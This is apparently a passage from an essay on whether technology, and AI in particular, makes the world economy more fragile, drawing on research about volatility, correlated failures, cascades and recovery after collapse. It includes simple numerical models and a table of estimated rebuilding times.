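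The pandemic is good evidence that a worldwide shock doesn't have to cause a collapse. But it left machines intact and most workers able to return, so it doesn't show what would happen if essential equipment stopped working everywhere. The CrowdStrike crashes did stop equipment in many countries, but technicians had a fix within hours.

### Do richer economies break down more easily?

Economic growth is steadier in rich countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what we would expect if technology made economies more fragile in everyday ways. *Technological Diversification* (Koren and Tenreyro, 2007) measured how much each country's annual growth varied within each decade from 1960 to 2000, across 585 combinations of country and decade. A country with twice the income per person of another had about 15% lower volatility on average. When each country was compared only with itself in other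 decades, a doubling of income went with a 19% fall in volatility.

They explain this by the number of inputs that firms use. A firm with many inputs depends less on each one and can shift work to the others if one becomes scarce. For instance, a steel maker that can process many grades of ore is more productive than one that needs the best grade, and a shortage of that grade hurts it less. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of a firm's productivity is σ²/n, where n is the number of inputs and σ² is the variance of each, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves the typical swing in productivity.

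In this model, the same invention raises efficiency and makes output steadier. Manheim concedes that some technology does both, such as computing that spreads work over many machines and keeps running when some fail. But his argument requires only one critical system to become more fragile as it becomes more efficient, so an average across the economy can't refute it.

The disagreement is over whether one input can replace another. Koren and Tenreyro assume that it can, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. If the elasticity is 2 and a firm has ten equally important inputs, losing one completely cuts output by 19% at first and leaves it 10% below its original level once the firm has moved its workers to the other nine. With an elasticity below 1, the same formula gives zero output when any input is missing, as on a farm that can't irrigate without its server. Firms can replace more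 inputs when they have more time, so annual growth figures mostly reflect the case where substitution is easier.

The data also measure incomes, not the number of technologies in use, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. Koren and Tenreyro checked one alternative, the size of the financial sector, and it didn't explain the pattern. But their related paper *Volatility and Development* found that countries become less specialized early in development and then slowly more specialized again. The steadying effect may therefore weaken in countries that are already rich.

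Wealth also makes protection easier to afford. A year's reserve of food costs half a year's income where people spend half their income on food, but only about five weeks' income where they spend a tenth. Manheim accepts that real abundance would make robustness easy, as in a future that Eric Drexler has described, but notes that in Robin Hanson's scenario of simulated human minds, competition leaves less surplus. AI may well make the world much richer, but that would not be enough by itself, because firms that bear only part of the cost of a failure buy too little protection even when they can afford more.

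### What can we learn from a calm record?

Natural disasters also kill far fewer people than they used to. In the 1920s and 1930s, droughts, floods, earthquakes and other disasters killed several hundred thousand people a year on average. In recent decades the average has been in the tens of thousands, although the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Financial losses have grown, but so has the value of what people own. Warnings, stronger buildings and food brought in from elsewhere have saved many lives, and that food depends on the same trade links that can spread a shortage.

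This record is strong evidence against the idea that technology has made ordinary disasters deadlier, but much weaker evidence about the risk of collapse. If the annual risk of a worldwide collapse had been 5%, the chance of getting through the past 80 years without one would have been less than 2%, so we can largely rule out a risk that high. If the annual risk had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 92%. Even that risk would be alarming, since it amounts to about a one in ten chance of collapse per century.

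One could estimate how often extreme failures happen from the frequency of medium-sized ones, but the pattern may not continue at larger sizes. Suppose failures that cost at least $1 billion happen ten times a year, those that cost at least $10 billion once a year, and those that cost at least $100 billion once a decade. If the pattern continues, a failure that costs at least $10 trillion happens about once in 1,000 years. In the model of coupled power and computer networks, however, data on smaller losses would not have revealed the sudden collapse.

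A good record can even mislead if the system keeps changing. Most of those 80 years came before cloud computing, and nearly all came before language models.

### When rarer failures are worse

Manheim argues that moderate spending on safety can make a collapse more likely. Frequent failures reveal weaknesses while people can still fix them. If a company spends enough to make failures less frequent but not to eliminate them, its systems have more time between failures to grow and for other systems to become dependent on them. By the next failure, the company may be four or five steps past the last safe design, with no practical way back. Similarly, when forest managers put out every small fire, dead wood builds up until a fire starts that they can't put out.

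Suppose that after every failure people fix whatever has become fragile, so the danger builds up again from zero. Suppose also that any failure after at least 50 years without one causes a collapse. If the chance of a failure is p each year, failures come every 1/p years on average, and a share (1 − p)⁵⁰ of them follow at least 50 years without a failure. The average wait for a collapse is therefore 1/(p(1 − p)⁵⁰) years.

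| Chance of a failure each year | Average time between failures | Average wait for a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1,940 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 260 years |
| 2% | 50 years | 137 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 165 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1,051 years |

A safety program that cuts the annual chance of failure from 10% to 2% makes a collapse about fourteen times as likely in any given year. To bring the risk of collapse below its original level, the program would have to make failures rarer than about one in 1,900 years.

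The claim can be true, but it depends on two assumptions built into the model. One is that the damage from a failure grows steeply with the length of the quiet period before it. If it doesn't, fewer failures are better. The other is that people fix weaknesses only after a real failure, but drills can reveal many of the same weaknesses with far less damage. Manheim offers reasoning for his claim but no measurements, so the claim is a better argument for regular drills than against spending on safety.

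### How a local shock would have to grow

Research on global catastrophes has mostly studied hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war one at a time. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the outcome depends as much on the world a hazard strikes as on the hazard. They separate the hazard from vulnerability, the properties of a system that determine how bad the damage will be, and from amplification, the process by which damage spreads. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, for example, a small hazard cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

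Risk can also be latent, lying dormant until conditions change. For example, a country might cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, but the planet could then warm very rapidly if the spraying stopped. Losing a fallback creates the same kind of risk.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think vulnerability is growing because the world is more connected, less diverse and more reliant on technology that no one person fully understands. They compare connection to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. This would explain how disasters could become less deadly in ordinary years while the worst case became worse. They offer a framework, but don't estimate how likely the worst case is.

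The sociologist Miguel Centeno leads a group at Princeton that studies the same problem. Princeton University's *Global Systemic Risk* (2022) describes the global system as the tightly coupled interactions that keep information, money, goods, services and people moving. In *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), Centeno and colleagues look for evidence in trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Miguel Centeno* (2016) gives the example of the 2010 volcanic eruption in Iceland, which stopped flights over Europe for six days and affected companies from fashion houses to electronics makers.

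Such cases are good evidence that shocks travel far, but none of them ended in collapse. The cascade on the Virginia grid in July 2026 also stopped after its second wave. To cause a worldwide collapse, the damage would have to keep growing as it spread through food, power and communications.

A shared cause could produce several large failures at once without a cascade. Manheim admits that several large independent failures are vanishingly unlikely to coincide, so his hypothesis depends on failures being correlated. He points out that competitors can share a weakness even without a common supplier. Processors from different companies predict which instructions a program will need next and start on them early, and researchers found closely related security flaws, including one named Spectre, in all the processors that used this technique. Attackers could have exploited those flaws very widely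 to read secrets, but that wouldn't have stopped the machines.

### What AI changes

People could lose the ability to return to simpler systems if AI maintains software that they can no longer maintain themselves. Suppose a bank's programs develop 100 faults a week, and AI fixes them all, but the staff could fix only 30 on their own. If the AI is unavailable for two days, the staff fix the urgent faults and the AI catches up later. If it is unavailable for a year, the bank has to shut down programs until the rest develop only about 30 faults a week. One bank doing this would be a disruption, but if the companies that run payments, power and food distribution all had to cut back by two-thirds at once, the result could be a collapse.

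People have often kept fragile machinery going by improvising. Manheim cites Richard Danzig's argument that competition pushes people out of this role, because automated systems work faster without them. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect greater use of AI in farming to make most people's food depend even more on advanced technology.

Faster repair lowers the risk of collapse, and the benefit can be large when stocks are about to run out. If a city has 10 days of water-treatment chemicals and the factory needs 14 days to recover, the city goes four days without. If AI cuts the repair to eight days, the city never runs out. AI can help only if it is still running, so a utility should be most cautious about relying on it to repair the power lines and networks it needs to run.

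The best reason to doubt the hypothesis is that AI can also find weak points. Manheim calls the assumption that fragility is hard to see "particularly critical", and says targeted backups could replace expensive general resilience if failures became easy to anticipate. AI already finds software flaws faster than many organizations can safely fix them. It could also search for hidden overlaps between suppliers. In research he cites, 12–13% of the direct suppliers of firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing depended on the same second-tier suppliers.

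After a flaw is found, someone still has to pay for the fix and install it before an attacker uses the flaw. Weaknesses that arise between systems are harder to find than mistakes in one program, because no single company has the data on both sides. If every sector searches with similar models, the searches may all miss the same weakness.

Shared errors are the most direct way that AI could connect sectors that used to fail separately. Suppose food distribution, payments and power each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three happen in the same year about once in a million years. If 5% of each sector's failures come from an error in AI that all three use, all three fail together about once in 2,000 years. Even if AI also halved the number of failures in each sector, they would fail together about once in 4,000 years. Nobody has measured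 what share of failures would come from such common errors, although the risk of a joint failure depends on that share far more than on how reliable each sector is.

### Recovering from a collapse

Whether a collapse would be permanent depends partly on how far it would set people back. In *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), Florian Jehn estimates how long each stage of rebuilding would take.

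| Stage | Rough time |
|---|---|
| From hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years |
| From early farming to a complex society without industry | 2,500 years |
| From there to an industrial society | 500 years |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn calls these estimates very rough and assumes favorable conditions, such as a stable, warm climate. The last stage is the least certain, because industry arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

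Most collapses would probably not send everyone back to hunting and gathering. If farming and libraries survived, people would start near the last stage. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years because it could use knowledge from countries that had already industrialized. Jehn expects survivors to lack this advantage and to need closer to 500 years. That seems too pessimistic if they still had technical books and working examples of machines, though they would have nobody to trade with for parts.

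*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines downturns over the past 30,000 years, using radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to population. By Jehn's account, most populations took 100 to 500 years to recover, and those that had suffered more downturns recovered faster. Jehn infers that modern societies, which have little experience of collapse, might recover slowly. The finding fits the worry about long quiet periods, but it is a correlation among much simpler societies, and whatever made some of them recover quickly may also have exposed them to more downturns.

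Arnscheidt and colleagues note that earlier generations have burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuels, so survivors might not be able to repeat the rapid growth in energy use that may have driven the first industrial revolution. Metals would be easier to get than before, because people could salvage them from ruined cities. If the surviving groups were too small or too scattered to cooperate, they could also die out later, even if the planet remained habitable.

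AI could help survivors at first. A model on a local computer with a solar panel could explain how to purify water or build a forge. But the computer would eventually break, and nobody could replace its chips without the supply chain that had collapsed. If people had stopped writing manuals because they could ask an AI, the knowledge would be lost with the last working machine. Printed instructions, hand tools and seeds that grow without industrial fertilizer would last longer, and they cost little to set aside now.
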